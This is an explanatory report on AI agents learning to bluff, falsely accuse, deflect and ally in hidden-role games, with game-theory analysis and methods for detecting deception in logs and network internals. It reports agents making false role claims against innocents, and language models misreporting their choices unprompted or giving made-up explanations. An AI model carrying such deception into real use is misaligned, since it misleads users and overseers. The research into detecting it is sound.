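# Bluffing, accusation and coalition formation in AI agents that learn hidden-role games

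## Hidden-role games and how agents learn to play them

In a hidden-role game, players receive secret team assignments, and most do not know who their teammates are. A small team, the informed minority, knows everyone's allegiance, and the larger team, the uninformed majority, has to identify the minority's members before they win. Some of the best-known examples are Werewolf (also called Mafia), Avalon and Among Us, and researchers use all three to study how artificial agents deceive, accuse and cooperate.

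*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which an agent on the werewolf team spoke last before a vote. Nobody had yet claimed to be the Seer, the one role that can check whether a player is a werewolf. The agent claimed the role, said it had checked player_4 during the night and found a werewolf, and urged the others to vote out player_4, who was innocent. The real Seer, if still alive, had no chance to reply before the vote. The agent's private reasoning mentioned both that it was the last to speak and that no Seer had come forward.

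How much of that move came from training on the game depends on the rules, the rewards and how the researchers built the agent.

### The three games

Dmitry Davidoff devised Mafia in Moscow in 1986, and a 1997 version replaced the gangsters with werewolves. Of the many variants, Xu and colleagues use one with seven players: two Werewolves who know each other, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. At night the Werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player (possibly themselves) without knowing the Werewolves' target. In the morning everyone hears who died, if anyone did. The survivors each speak once in a fixed order, then all vote or abstain at the same time. Whoever gets the most votes leaves the game without revealing their role. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win as soon as they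 make up half of the remaining players.

This means a single false accusation on the first day can decide the game. If the Werewolves kill someone on the first night and the village votes out an innocent player the next day, two Werewolves and three others remain, and the next kill ends the game unless the Doctor protects the victim. The village also has little to check claims against, since the only public facts are the deaths, statements and votes.

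Avalon gives players harder evidence about one another's roles. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player game, in which three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows every role, and one of the Spies is the Assassin. The game has up to five rounds. In each, a player proposes a mission team of two or three, and all five players vote openly. If a majority rejects the team, the next player proposes one, and the Spies win after five rejections in a row. If a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a card for success or failure. Resistance members must play success, Spies may play either, and one failure card makes the mission fail. Everyone sees the number of failure cards but not who played them, so when a two-person mission fails,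 at least one of the two must be a Spy.

The Spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and the Spies still win if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer the team without appearing to know too much, so the majority has something to hide as well. There are only 60 ways to deal the roles (ten possible pairs of Spies, two choices of Assassin, three of Merlin), but the number of possible sequences of proposals and votes grows quickly. Serrino and colleagues estimate that there are at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could tell apart, more than the roughly 10⁴⁷ positions in chess.

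Among Us, a video game from 2018, adds physical movement. Crewmates walk around a spaceship completing tasks, while one or more impostors try to kill them unobserved. A player who finds a body can report it, which brings everyone to a meeting to talk and vote. Research versions simplify the game. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built one for *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms. Players see only what happens in their own room, and a crewmate busy with a task sees nothing, not even a killing next to them. The impostor must wait between kills. At a meeting, the living players speak twice each in random order, and the player with the most votes is ejected, unless there is a tie or abstention gets the most votes. Crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting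 the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is left. A statement such as "I saw Green leave that room" can be true or false, and another player may have witnessed what happened.

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) is a related game without language, in which voting is the only explicit means of communication. Crewmates carry fuel cells to a central store while an impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote starts when another crewmate witnesses a freezing from outside the beam's range, or after 200 time steps without a vote. Voting lasts 25 steps, during which players can change their votes and see how everyone voted one step earlier.

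### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes something, takes an action and, from time to time, receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities over actions. One complete game is an episode. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better results than expected become more probable and actions with worse results become less so. Over many repetitions this pushes the policy towards a high value of

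E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ],

the expected sum of the rewards rₜ at each step t, where γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

The agent also needs other players to train with. In self-play, it trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Serrino and colleagues trained their Avalon agent, DeepRole, this way, using no human games. DeepRole combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. In co-training, several separate agents learn together. Kopparapu and colleagues trained five at once for a billion time steps, with one always as the impostor and four always as crewmates. Each agent in such a group adapts to four others that are also learning, so the strategy it learns may work only with those four.

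Chance also affects what agents learn, because training uses random numbers at many points, including in setting the network's initial weights and choosing each action. A random seed is the number that fixes this sequence, and researchers repeat a training run with different seeds to see whether the result holds up. In *Hidden Agenda*, ten runs of the same set-up settled into three quite different patterns of play, so a behaviour that appears in one run may be missing from another.

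The natural reward in these games is a win or a loss, which carries little information about any single decision. Suppose that in an Among Us meeting three crewmates vote for the impostor and the fourth votes for an innocent player. The impostor is ejected and all four crewmates receive +1, including the one who was wrong. In another game, a crewmate votes correctly but the others do not, the crew eventually loses, and that crewmate receives −1. The value of a message is even harder to learn, because a message affects the result only through what other players believe, how they then vote and what happens afterwards. These accidents average out over enough games, but the number needed can be very large. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, took a model that they had already trained to identify impostors and continued its training with rewards for winning and for completing tasks. The model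 soon lost this ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

A common remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward for an intermediate step. In *Hidden Agenda*, a win is worth +4 and a loss −4, but crewmates also earn 0.25 for picking up or depositing fuel, the impostor earns 1 for freezing a crewmate, and the frozen crewmate loses 1. In Werewolf, Xu and colleagues gave 100 points for a win, took away 100 for a loss, and added one to five points for events such as a successful kill or a vote for the right player. Shaping speeds up learning but makes the results harder to interpret, since an agent that does what it was directly rewarded for has not discovered very much.

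### Language models as players

A large language model is a network first trained on a huge body of human text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To turn one into a player, Sarkar and colleagues write the whole game as text, including what the player has seen, its earlier moves and everything said in meetings. During the movement phase, the model picks from a set of tokens that each represent one legal action. In meetings it can write freely, up to 20 tokens at a time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's existing weights as it would for any other policy, a second stage of training called fine-tuning.

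Reward alone gives the model no reason to keep writing English. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises something like

E[Σₜ (γᵗ rₜ − λ log(π(aₜ) / π₀(aₜ)))].

Here π(aₜ) is the probability the model now gives its action, π₀(aₜ) is the probability the original model would have given it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When Sarkar and colleagues set λ too low, their models produced random tokens in meetings after only a few rounds of training. The penalty keeps the conversation readable by holding the agent close to the original model, so the agent also stays close to the ways of talking, and perhaps of arguing and accusing, that it learned from people.

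In the 2023 Werewolf system, the language model is not trained. It proposes three candidate actions, and a much smaller network, trained by reinforcement learning, selects one. The false Seer claim described above was one of these selected candidates. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space Policy Optimization* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system from the same group that does train the language model. A game-solving algorithm first estimates which kinds of statement serve each role best, and the researchers then fine-tune the model to prefer them.

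An agent built on a language model can start with a bias toward particular actions. Xu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to work out the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors and then play it. In all 100 games it correctly concluded that it should choose at random, but it showed a clear preference for rock. In Werewolf, an agent that used only a language model tended to kill player_0 on the first night, when it had no information about anyone and an unpredictable choice would have been best. Adding a trained policy made the choice almost uniform.

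Some habits that models have before training on a game are obviously useless, but others are more of a problem for researchers because they look like good play. Sarkar and colleagues noticed that impostors running on the base model, with no impostor training, already answered strong crewmates with accusations of their own, though less often than trained impostors did. They suggest that the model was copying the style of earlier speakers. By contrast, some statements the 2025 Werewolf system produced before fine-tuning revealed that the speaker was a werewolf.

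Networks trained from scratch, such as DeepRole and the agents in *Hidden Agenda*, have no human text or human games to copy. If one of them appears to bluff, it cannot be imitating people, but the rules, the rewards or the training partners might still explain the behavior.

### What counts as a bluff, an accusation, a deflection or a coalition

Words like "bluff" come from human play and carry assumptions about intention, so this report defines them as far as possible by what players do and what effect it has.

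A bluff is an action or statement that helps a player by making others more likely to hold a false belief about that player's role or knowledge. It need not be a lie or even involve words. Serrino and colleagues describe a game between a human and four DeepRole agents in which one Resistance agent kept voting against missions that contained no Spies, which exasperated the human. The agent was Merlin, so it knew those missions were safe, but voting as if it did not know could protect it from the Assassin.

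An accusation is a statement, signal or vote that singles out another player as a member of the hidden team. It may be true, as in one of the Werewolf games that Xu and colleagues print in full, where the real Seer announced on the second day that player_3 was a Werewolf and all five other players voted player_3 out.

Deflection means moving suspicion from oneself or a teammate to someone else, often by a counter-accusation. The impostors that Sarkar and colleagues trained did this by accusing a crewmate in the style crewmates used. This sometimes worked because crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to go along with others' claims.

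A coalition is two or more players who support each other's actions or votes more than shared information alone would explain. Kopparapu and colleagues report that some of their crewmates moved in pairs and that partners also voted together. This alone doesn't establish a coalition, because two crewmates who stand side by side see the same things and would often vote alike even if neither paid attention to the other. To tell the difference, an analyst has to check the action log, the time-stamped record of roles, observations, moves, messages and votes. Players can also hide an alliance by voting against an ally. In another of the Werewolf examples, a Werewolf voted against its own teammate, whom the Seer had already exposed, to keep its cover.

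### What "emergent" means

Researchers often call behaviour of this kind emergent. In this report, a behaviour is emergent if nobody directly rewarded it, demonstrated it or instructed the agent to do it. Few behaviours clearly meet all three conditions, so emergence is better treated as a matter of degree.

Xu and colleagues list the false Seer claim among their agents' emergent behaviours. No prompt told the agent to pose as the Seer, but the reward gave the Werewolves five points whenever the village voted out an innocent player, and another point for individual votes against innocents. The small network began by copying the choices of agents that ran on a language model alone, and some of its training partners had instructions to be an "aggressive accuser" and to divert suspicion from themselves. The language model that wrote the claim had also very probably been trained on text about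 people playing Werewolf, where posing as the Seer is a standard trick. Reinforcement learning therefore explains only the narrower skill of choosing that statement over two others at that moment.

The counter-accusations in Among Us are less emergent than they appear. During training, Sarkar and colleagues rewarded impostors for messages that lowered the crewmates' belief in the true answer, which comes close to rewarding deflection itself. The pairing in *Hidden Agenda* is more plausibly emergent, because agents were not directly rewarded for it and had no text to imitate. However, crewmates lost a point when frozen, so staying near a witness could benefit them indirectly.

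DeepRole's Merlin probably comes closest to fully meeting the definition. Its designers built in logical deduction about who could be a Spy, but the payoff depended only on winning or losing, and they gave Merlin no instruction to act ignorant. It is unclear, though, whether Merlin was bluffing at all. People who watched a single game inferred that it rejected good missions to seem ignorant, but a policy that varied its votes for some other reason could have produced the same rejections.

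## What game theory predicts about bluffing and accusation

A player that cares only about winning can have good reason to bluff. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains why, and in simple games it gives how often the player should bluff.

### Why bluffing pays

The simplest case comes from poker. Two players start with one unit in the pot. Player I draws a card that is either certain to win or certain to lose, and only Player I sees it. Player I can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet one more unit. If Player I bets, Player II can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson solve this game for any size of pot and bet in *The Endgame in Poker*.

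Player I should always bet with a winning card, so the only difficulty is what to do with a losing one. If Player I never bets with it, Player II can safely fold to every bet, and winning cards earn the pot and nothing more. If Player I bets with it too often, Player II calls every time and profits. The best rate is the one at which Player II does equally well by calling and by folding. A call risks one unit to win two (the pot and Player I's bet). If a fraction q of all bets are bluffs, a call therefore earns on average

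2q − (1 − q),

while a fold earns nothing. The two are equal when q = 1/3, so one bet in three should be a bluff. With a pot of P and a bet of B, the condition becomes q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives

q = B / (P + 2B).

The larger the bet relative to the pot, the larger the share of Player I's bets that should be bluffs. That share is one in four when the bet is half the pot and two in five when it is twice the pot. Player II should fold with probability B/(P + B), which is half the time in the example, because at that rate a bluff gains Player I nothing on average.

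*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* covers a game in which Player I draws a winning card one time in four. The best strategy for Player I is to bluff with one losing card in six. If Player I never bluffed, Player II would always fold to a bet, and Player I would win an average of a quarter of a unit per deal. With the bluffs, the average rises to three eighths. The bluffs themselves gain nothing, and the whole increase comes from the winning cards, because Player II now has to call half of all bets. The calculation uses only the payoffs and the fact that one player knows something the other doesn't, so it would also hold between two machines.

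However, game theory does not always predict a single bluffing frequency. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solved a game with three cards, numbered 1 to 3, in which each player antes one unit, receives one card and may bet one unit. The first player can bluff with the 1 anywhere from never to a third of the time and do equally well, provided they open with a bet on the 3 exactly three times as often. If the first player passes, a second player holding the 1 has to bluff exactly a third of the time. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player should never bluff.

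### How a town does without information

To judge whether accusations help a group, one needs to know how the group would do without them. Take a game of Mafia with five players, one of them a mafioso, no special roles and a day vote before the first night. If everyone votes at random, the town removes the mafioso on the first day with probability 1/5. Otherwise a citizen leaves, the mafioso kills another during the night, and the three survivors get one more vote, which succeeds with probability 1/3. The town therefore wins with probability

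1/5 + (4/5)(1/3) = 7/15,

or about 47% of the time.

The village's baseline chance of winning depends heavily on the rules. In the seven-player Werewolf game that Xu and colleagues used, a village that voted at random and got no help from its Seer or Doctor would win only one game in twelve, because it would have to vote out a Werewolf on the first day (probability 1/3) and again on the second (1/4).

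Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) prove in *Mafia* that a town without a detective cannot beat random voting, even if its players can talk, as long as the mafia plays well. The town's best strategy is a public lottery. All players announce a random number at the same moment, the sum of the numbers picks out one player, and everyone votes for that player. No other plan can do better, because the mafiosi can behave exactly as citizens would until they hold a majority, and nothing anyone says or does before then distinguishes them. The announcements have to be simultaneous because a mafioso who spoke last could choose a number that pointed to a citizen.

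Braverman and colleagues then find that the game is fair when the number of mafiosi, M, is proportional to √R, where R is the number of players. This is a very small share of a large group. The proof relies on the quantity M(M − 1)/R, whose expected value stays the same from one day to the next under random voting. If M is much smaller than √R, this quantity starts close to zero and is unlikely to grow large enough for several mafiosi to survive until few players remain. In simulations, the two sides were evenly matched at about 0.643√R mafiosi. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) uses an exact solution to show that the multiplier approaches 0.6745 as the group grows, so about 670 mafiosi would have an even chance in a group of a million.

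Braverman and colleagues prove that adding a single detective, who learns one player's allegiance each night, gives the citizens a real chance of winning against a mafia of up to one player in 49, however large the group. In their strategy, the detective compiles a list of confirmed citizens, sends it privately to the people on it, and then, without accusing anyone, asks the town to vote the detective out. Elimination reveals a player's role in this version of the game, so the detective's death proves that the list is genuine. The listed citizens can then coordinate their votes much as the mafia does. If several players claim to be the detective, the town eliminates them all in turn, so a mafioso has no reason to make the claim.

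In Xu and colleagues' Werewolf game, a player's role stays secret after elimination, so the village can't test a Seer claim this way, and a Werewolf risks much less by making a false one.

A win rate far from the random baseline shows that the players are not just voting blindly against a mafia that blends in, but it does not show what they are doing instead. Huang and Xiao had language-model agents play Mafia in groups of various sizes, some without discussion. In six of the nine group compositions they compared, towns that could not discuss found mafiosi less often than random voting would have. The mafia could still coordinate its votes and choose whom to kill at night. Either might explain the result, but Huang and Xiao did not run experiments to separate the two.

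### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked. Such messages can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. In the founding model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), a better-informed sender reports only which of several ranges contains the truth, so the receiver learns something but not everything. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. But when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, talk is useless, because every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as meaningless babble (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes).

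In a hidden-role game, listeners don't know whether the speaker is a teammate or an enemy. They should therefore learn nothing from "I am a villager", since members of either team would gain by being believed. A Seer claim works more like a bet in poker. If only real Seers made it, the village would believe it and a Werewolf would gain by making it too, but if Werewolves made it all the time, the village would stop listening. One would expect skilled Werewolves to make the claim some of the time, at a rate that depends on what the village loses by trusting a false claim and by ignoring a true one.

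Real players may reach a similar outcome in a different way. In the first games that Huang and Xiao's agents played with simultaneous discussion, 91% of citizens' opening statements included an explicit claim to be a citizen, compared with 30% of mafiosi's. The first day's vote picked a mafioso three times as often as a random vote would. Theory suggests that the mafiosi should then have started copying the claim. Instead, after the agents had rewritten their private strategy notes once or twice between games, most of the citizens stopped making it, and leaving it out no longer marked a player as a likely mafioso. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models might behave differently.

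Talk becomes more valuable when players can check it against other evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable information, in which people can keep quiet but cannot lie. Most hidden-role games fall between the two, since a witness in Among Us or a failed mission in Avalon can contradict what a player said. A lie about these events can expose the liar and limits what the liar can plausibly say later. It is safer to lie about something no one else could have seen, such as a Seer's check during the night.

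A statement that no one can check directly may still become useful if a second player knows something related. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players, two good and one bad, in which the good team must elect a good player to win. If the two good players hold identical role cards, the bad player can pretend to hold one too, and the good team wins at most two times in three. If one good player's card is instead labelled A and the other's B, and everyone announces a label, the good team wins every time, even though the labels have no other meaning in the game. When two players announce the same label, the third is certainly good, and when one player announces neither A nor B, both of the others are good.

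### Equilibrium when teammates are strangers

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Carminati and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for hidden-role games, because a team can be stuck with a bad plan that no member can fix alone. A common alternative for team games lets each team coordinate in private before play begins, but in a hidden-role game the teams do not exist yet. If the majority could agree on a secret password, its members would recognise one another immediately, which would defeat the purpose of the game.

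The definition of a hidden-role equilibrium assumes that the majority chooses its strategy first, including its rules for communicating, and that the minority knows this strategy and responds as well as it can. The value of the game is the best result the majority can guarantee itself under these assumptions.

The majority's chance of winning depends on who can talk to whom. In one example, n players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. One of them is secretly an adversary, and the others, who form the majority, win only if all n choices match. Without communication, the majority wins with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1/16 for five players. Public discussion does not help, because the adversary hears everything and can choose whichever number is less likely to match. If pairs of players can also exchange private messages, the probability rises to 1/(n + 1), or 1/6 for five players.

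Private messages are so useful because they let players run cryptographic protocols that imitate a trusted mediator, as long as most players are honest. Each player reports to this mediator and receives an instruction. Members of the minority can lie to the mediator, but only by saying something an honest player could have said, since anything else would give them away. This restriction shrinks the problem enough for Carminati and colleagues to solve several versions of Avalon exactly. The table gives the probability that the Resistance wins under optimal play. Mordred is a Spy whom Merlin cannot see. Percival, on the Resistance side, sees Merlin and the Spy Morgana but cannot tell which is which.

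| Special roles in play | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 0.558 | too large to solve |

The first figure arises because five players can form ten possible Resistance trios, and the game effectively gives the Resistance three guesses at the right one. Adding Merlin more than doubles its chances. With Merlin, the Resistance always completes three missions, and it loses only if the Assassin then names Merlin, which happens one time in three. The Assassin would do just as well by picking one of the three Resistance members at random, so under optimal play Merlin can guide the team without giving the Assassin any clue to who Merlin is.

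In the version with two Mordreds, Merlin sees no Spies and so has no useful information. The Resistance wins less often than with no special roles, because the Assassin gets a guess at Merlin. The role still helps with the missions, because if only one player claims to be Merlin, that player must be telling the truth. With five players, this leaves six possible Resistance trios instead of ten, so the Resistance completes three missions half the time instead of 30% of the time. The Spies could also claim the role to confuse matters, but in the equilibrium that Carminati and colleagues describe, they never do. They act like ordinary Resistance members and try to work out who Merlin is from the missions. A false claim to a special role, like the one the Werewolf agent made, is therefore not always part of good play.

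These solutions are hard to compare with what people or trained agents do. Carminati and colleagues expect most of the optimal strategies to be inscrutable to humans, and people cannot run cryptographic protocols in their heads. The imaginary mediator also picks every mission team and tells everyone to approve it, so players learn nothing from the votes, and Merlin never rejects a safe mission as DeepRole's Merlin did. DeepRole's agents exchanged no messages and could share or hide what they knew only through their moves, so this difference doesn't make their votes mistakes.

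### From theory to trained agents

An agent can learn to play in ways that look like bluffing without anyone calculating how often it should bluff. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called DeepNash entirely through self-play. Stratego is a two-player board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, so players hide the strength of their pieces rather than their allegiance. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the Gravon games website.

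In one of these matches, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if it were the powerful 10. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy. Perolat and colleagues call this a positive bluff, because a weak piece passes for a strong one. In a negative bluff, DeepNash moved its real 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

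Perolat and colleagues chose these positions as illustrations, and they say they use words like "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. The examples show that such moves occurred and worked, but comparing them with the poker calculation would also require knowing how often DeepNash chases an 8 with a real 10.

DeepNash's training method is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game protects an agent against any opponent. Carminati and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning in hidden-role games, including DeepRole, has no such theoretical guarantees. Game theory can identify the behaviour that would do best against opponents who respond perfectly, but a trained agent has adapted to the particular players it met. Its bluffing rate is also weak evidence of what it has learned. In Kuhn's game, a first player that never bluffs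 and one that bluffs a third of the time can both be playing perfectly, and an observer would have to see how each plays its strong cards to know whether either is.

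## How bluffs, accusations and alliances are read from game records

The same sentence can be a bluff from one player and an honest mistake from another. Suppose someone in an Among Us meeting falsely says that White was alone with the victim. This is probably a bluff if the speaker is the impostor who did the killing, and it is an error if the speaker is a crewmate who mixed up two players, but a researcher who has only the transcript can't tell which.

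### What the log has to contain

The action log has to include each player's true role, what they could see at each moment, and what they did and said. Votes taken during a discussion are also useful alongside the final ones, because they show when players changed their minds.

It also helps to know the probability the policy gave each option, because agents often choose actions at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a language model can strongly favour the truthful answer and still occasionally produce a false one. Without the probabilities, that false answer would look like a choice to lie.

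Researchers can save copies of the agents at different stages of training and rerun the same situation with each copy to find out when a behaviour first appeared. The behaviour may have been there from the start, as counter-accusations were in Sarkar and colleagues' base model.

Logs of language models often include written reasoning too. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, recorded it for every action in 1,100 games of Among Us. However, an agent's explanation may not give the real cause of its action, particularly if it comes afterwards. Shkolnikov describes a model told to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". If researchers repeat the conversation identically up to the point where they ask for the number, the model may name a different one each time. It can't have settled on any of them beforehand, because its state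 was the same in every run. An agent asked to explain an earlier accusation may make up a reason in the same way.

### Eight invented games

An invented log of five agents playing eight short games illustrates what the various methods can and cannot show. Red is always the impostor and breaks a machine in every game, while Blue, Green, White and Yellow are crewmates. The agents get new names each game, so nobody can recognise Red from an earlier one. After the sabotage, everyone casts a trial vote, speaks once and casts a final vote.

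| Game | Did Blue and Green see the sabotage? | Red accuses | Blue's vote, trial → final | Green's vote, trial → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | Blue | Red → Red | Red → Red |
| 5 | No | White | Abstain → White | Abstain → White |
| 6 | No | White | Abstain → White | Abstain → Abstain |
| 7 | No | White | Abstain → Abstain | White → White |
| 8 | No | Nobody | Abstain → Abstain | Abstain → Abstain |

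Blue and Green also accuse Red in games 1–4, and Yellow accuses White in game 5. No one makes any other accusations. White and Yellow never see the sabotage.

### Comparing roles

The simplest method is to count how often each role does something. Red, the impostor, made an accusation in seven of eight speeches (88%), and the crewmates did so in nine of 32 (28%). This difference could simply reflect what the players knew. Red always knew who had committed the sabotage. Blue and Green accused someone every time they had seen it, while crewmates who had seen nothing did so in only one of 24 speeches. The targets are more revealing than the rates, because all seven of Red's accusations named players whom Red knew to be innocent.

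Comparisons by role assume that the roles differ only in the respect the researcher is studying, and this assumption can fail badly. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between language models. A simple text classifier distinguished the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but it also distinguished the village's own special roles, such as the Seer, from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy. Much of what it picked up may have been the way players talk in a particular role.

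Cui and colleagues therefore compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the length of each statement and the model that produced it. They also allowed for statements influencing one another within a game. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty, but also more words expressing uncertainty. They seemed more emotional too, but almost all of that difference came from *tai*, the Chinese word for "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the gap shrank from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary matches per 100 words. The remaining differences don't show that the werewolves were lying, because werewolves also know more than villagers and have different goals, and nobody checked whether the statements were true.

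### Before and after a message

Researchers can also compare what listeners believe before and after someone speaks. After Red accuses White in games 5–7, votes against White by Blue and Green rise from one in six to four in six. In game 8, Red accuses nobody and no vote changes.

Yellow also accused White in game 5, so Red may not be solely responsible for what looks like a successful deflection. Without that game, the votes go only from one in four to two in four. The method assumes that nothing else between the two measurements could have changed the listeners' minds, which is rarely true of a group discussion. Red might also accuse White because others already suspect White, as Green does in game 7.

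Researchers can take measurements more often by asking the agents directly. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played Werewolf, and every listener rated the speaker's deceptiveness from 0 to 1 after each statement. The speaker's running score became 0.7 times the new rating plus 0.3 times the old score. Average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% to 49% after the Seer revealed what its night-time checks had found. Ratings like these are more sensitive than votes, and Sarkar and colleagues used changes in belief as a training reward. But relying on them means assuming that agents act on the numbers they state and that the constant questions don't change how they play.

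### When two players vote alike

Evidence for a coalition often starts with a pair of players who keep voting the same way. Kopparapu and colleagues, for instance, tabulate votes and distances for each pair of agents. The difficulty is that good players will agree often even if they ignore each other. Suppose two crewmates each vote for the impostor 80% of the time and spread their other votes evenly over the same four options, so that each of those gets 5%. If they vote independently, they agree with probability

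0.8² + 4(0.05²) = 0.65.

An agreement rate of 65% is therefore no evidence of an alliance. The agreement rate expected without an alliance also rises as players improve. If two players independently vote for the impostor 95% of the time, they agree in about 90% of votes.

The formula needs known voting rates and assumes that the two players' votes are independent. A shuffling test needs only the log. In the invented games, Blue and Green cast the same final vote six times out of eight. To see how often this would happen by chance, the test keeps Blue's votes in place and rearranges Green's eight votes (four for Red, two for White and two abstentions) among the games. The 420 possible arrangements produce three matches on average, and only 21 of them, or 5%, produce six or more, so by a common statistical standard Blue and Green seem to be coordinating.

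However, this shuffle mixes games in which both players saw Red break the machine with games in which neither saw anything. A fairer test rearranges Green's votes only among games where the two players had the same evidence. Games 1–4 then always match, because all the votes are for Red. In games 5–8, Green's two votes for White and two abstentions can fall in six orders, which match Blue's votes in two games on average. The expected total is now six matches, the same as in the log, so the matching votes are no longer evidence of an alliance.

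This log was too short to reveal an alliance anyway. Even if Blue and Green had voted identically in all four of the later games, one in six orderings of the votes would produce the same match by chance. With hundreds of games, a researcher would try a few thousand random shuffles instead of listing every ordering, and would group the games by what both players had heard as well as what they had seen.

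Comparing allies only with players who had the same evidence hides part of the coalition if the allies walk around together, because they then see the same things as a result of being allies. It is therefore worth testing separately whether they stay close to each other more than chance would explain.

### Changing one thing and playing on

The most direct way to find out a message's effect is to replay the game from just before it with a different message. For game 6, a researcher could have Red say something neutral, run the rest of the game a thousand times, and compare the votes against White with those from a thousand runs using the original accusation. This requires the saved agents and the full state of the game. It also assumes that the listeners respond sensibly to the replacement. If Red always accuses somebody, a neutral remark might confuse agents that have only trained with Red.

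Researchers can also change the situation so that lying brings no benefit. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play simple two-player games. The model chose option A or B, then sent a message to the other player, who chose next. In one variation, the other player chose before the message arrived, so lying could not affect the result. All the models misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. If the misreports were only careless errors, they should be about equally common whether or not lying could help.

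### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Researchers with access to an agent's network can look for beliefs that the agent does not state. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as who the impostor is, from the network's internal activity. The true roles in the log are the correct answers for training. If a probe correctly identifies Red as the impostor from a crewmate's network while the crewmate is accusing White, the crewmate may be contradicting its own information.

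The main assumption is that the agent uses the information the probe finds, but a network can contain traces of a fact that play no part in its decisions. Researchers can test the assumption by altering the relevant activity and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Shkolnikov cites work that has found such changes in language models.

A probe trained on ordinary factual statements might also fail in a hidden-role game, because the model is speaking as a character, such as a werewolf. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

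### How far labels can be trusted

Most studies of conversation in these games rely on labels, with people or a language model reading each message and deciding whether it is, say, a false alibi or a counter-accusation. The usual check is whether two labellers agree. As with votes, some of the agreement is due to chance, and a common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

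In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft and identified 23 types of deceptive act, including impostors backing up each other's claims and players saying one thing in chat and voting another way. Two of the researchers first labelled 48 games separately, without a shared list of types. One found an average of 63 acts per game and the other 94. After they merged their lists, agreement (κ) was 0.79 between the two people and 0.71 between a person and the language model Qwen3.6-27B, which then labelled the remaining games. The 0.79 seems to be based on only ten games. Four other models scored between 0.55 and 0.68 on the same material, and one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, dropped to 0.32 on games played by a different model.

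Qwen also had information that an ordinary transcript wouldn't contain. The logs included private notes on the impostors' actions, some of them inserted automatically by the software. When a note recorded that the impostor was stalking a particular player to set up a kill, for example, labelling the action as stalking required little inference. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviours they label as deception may just be competent play.

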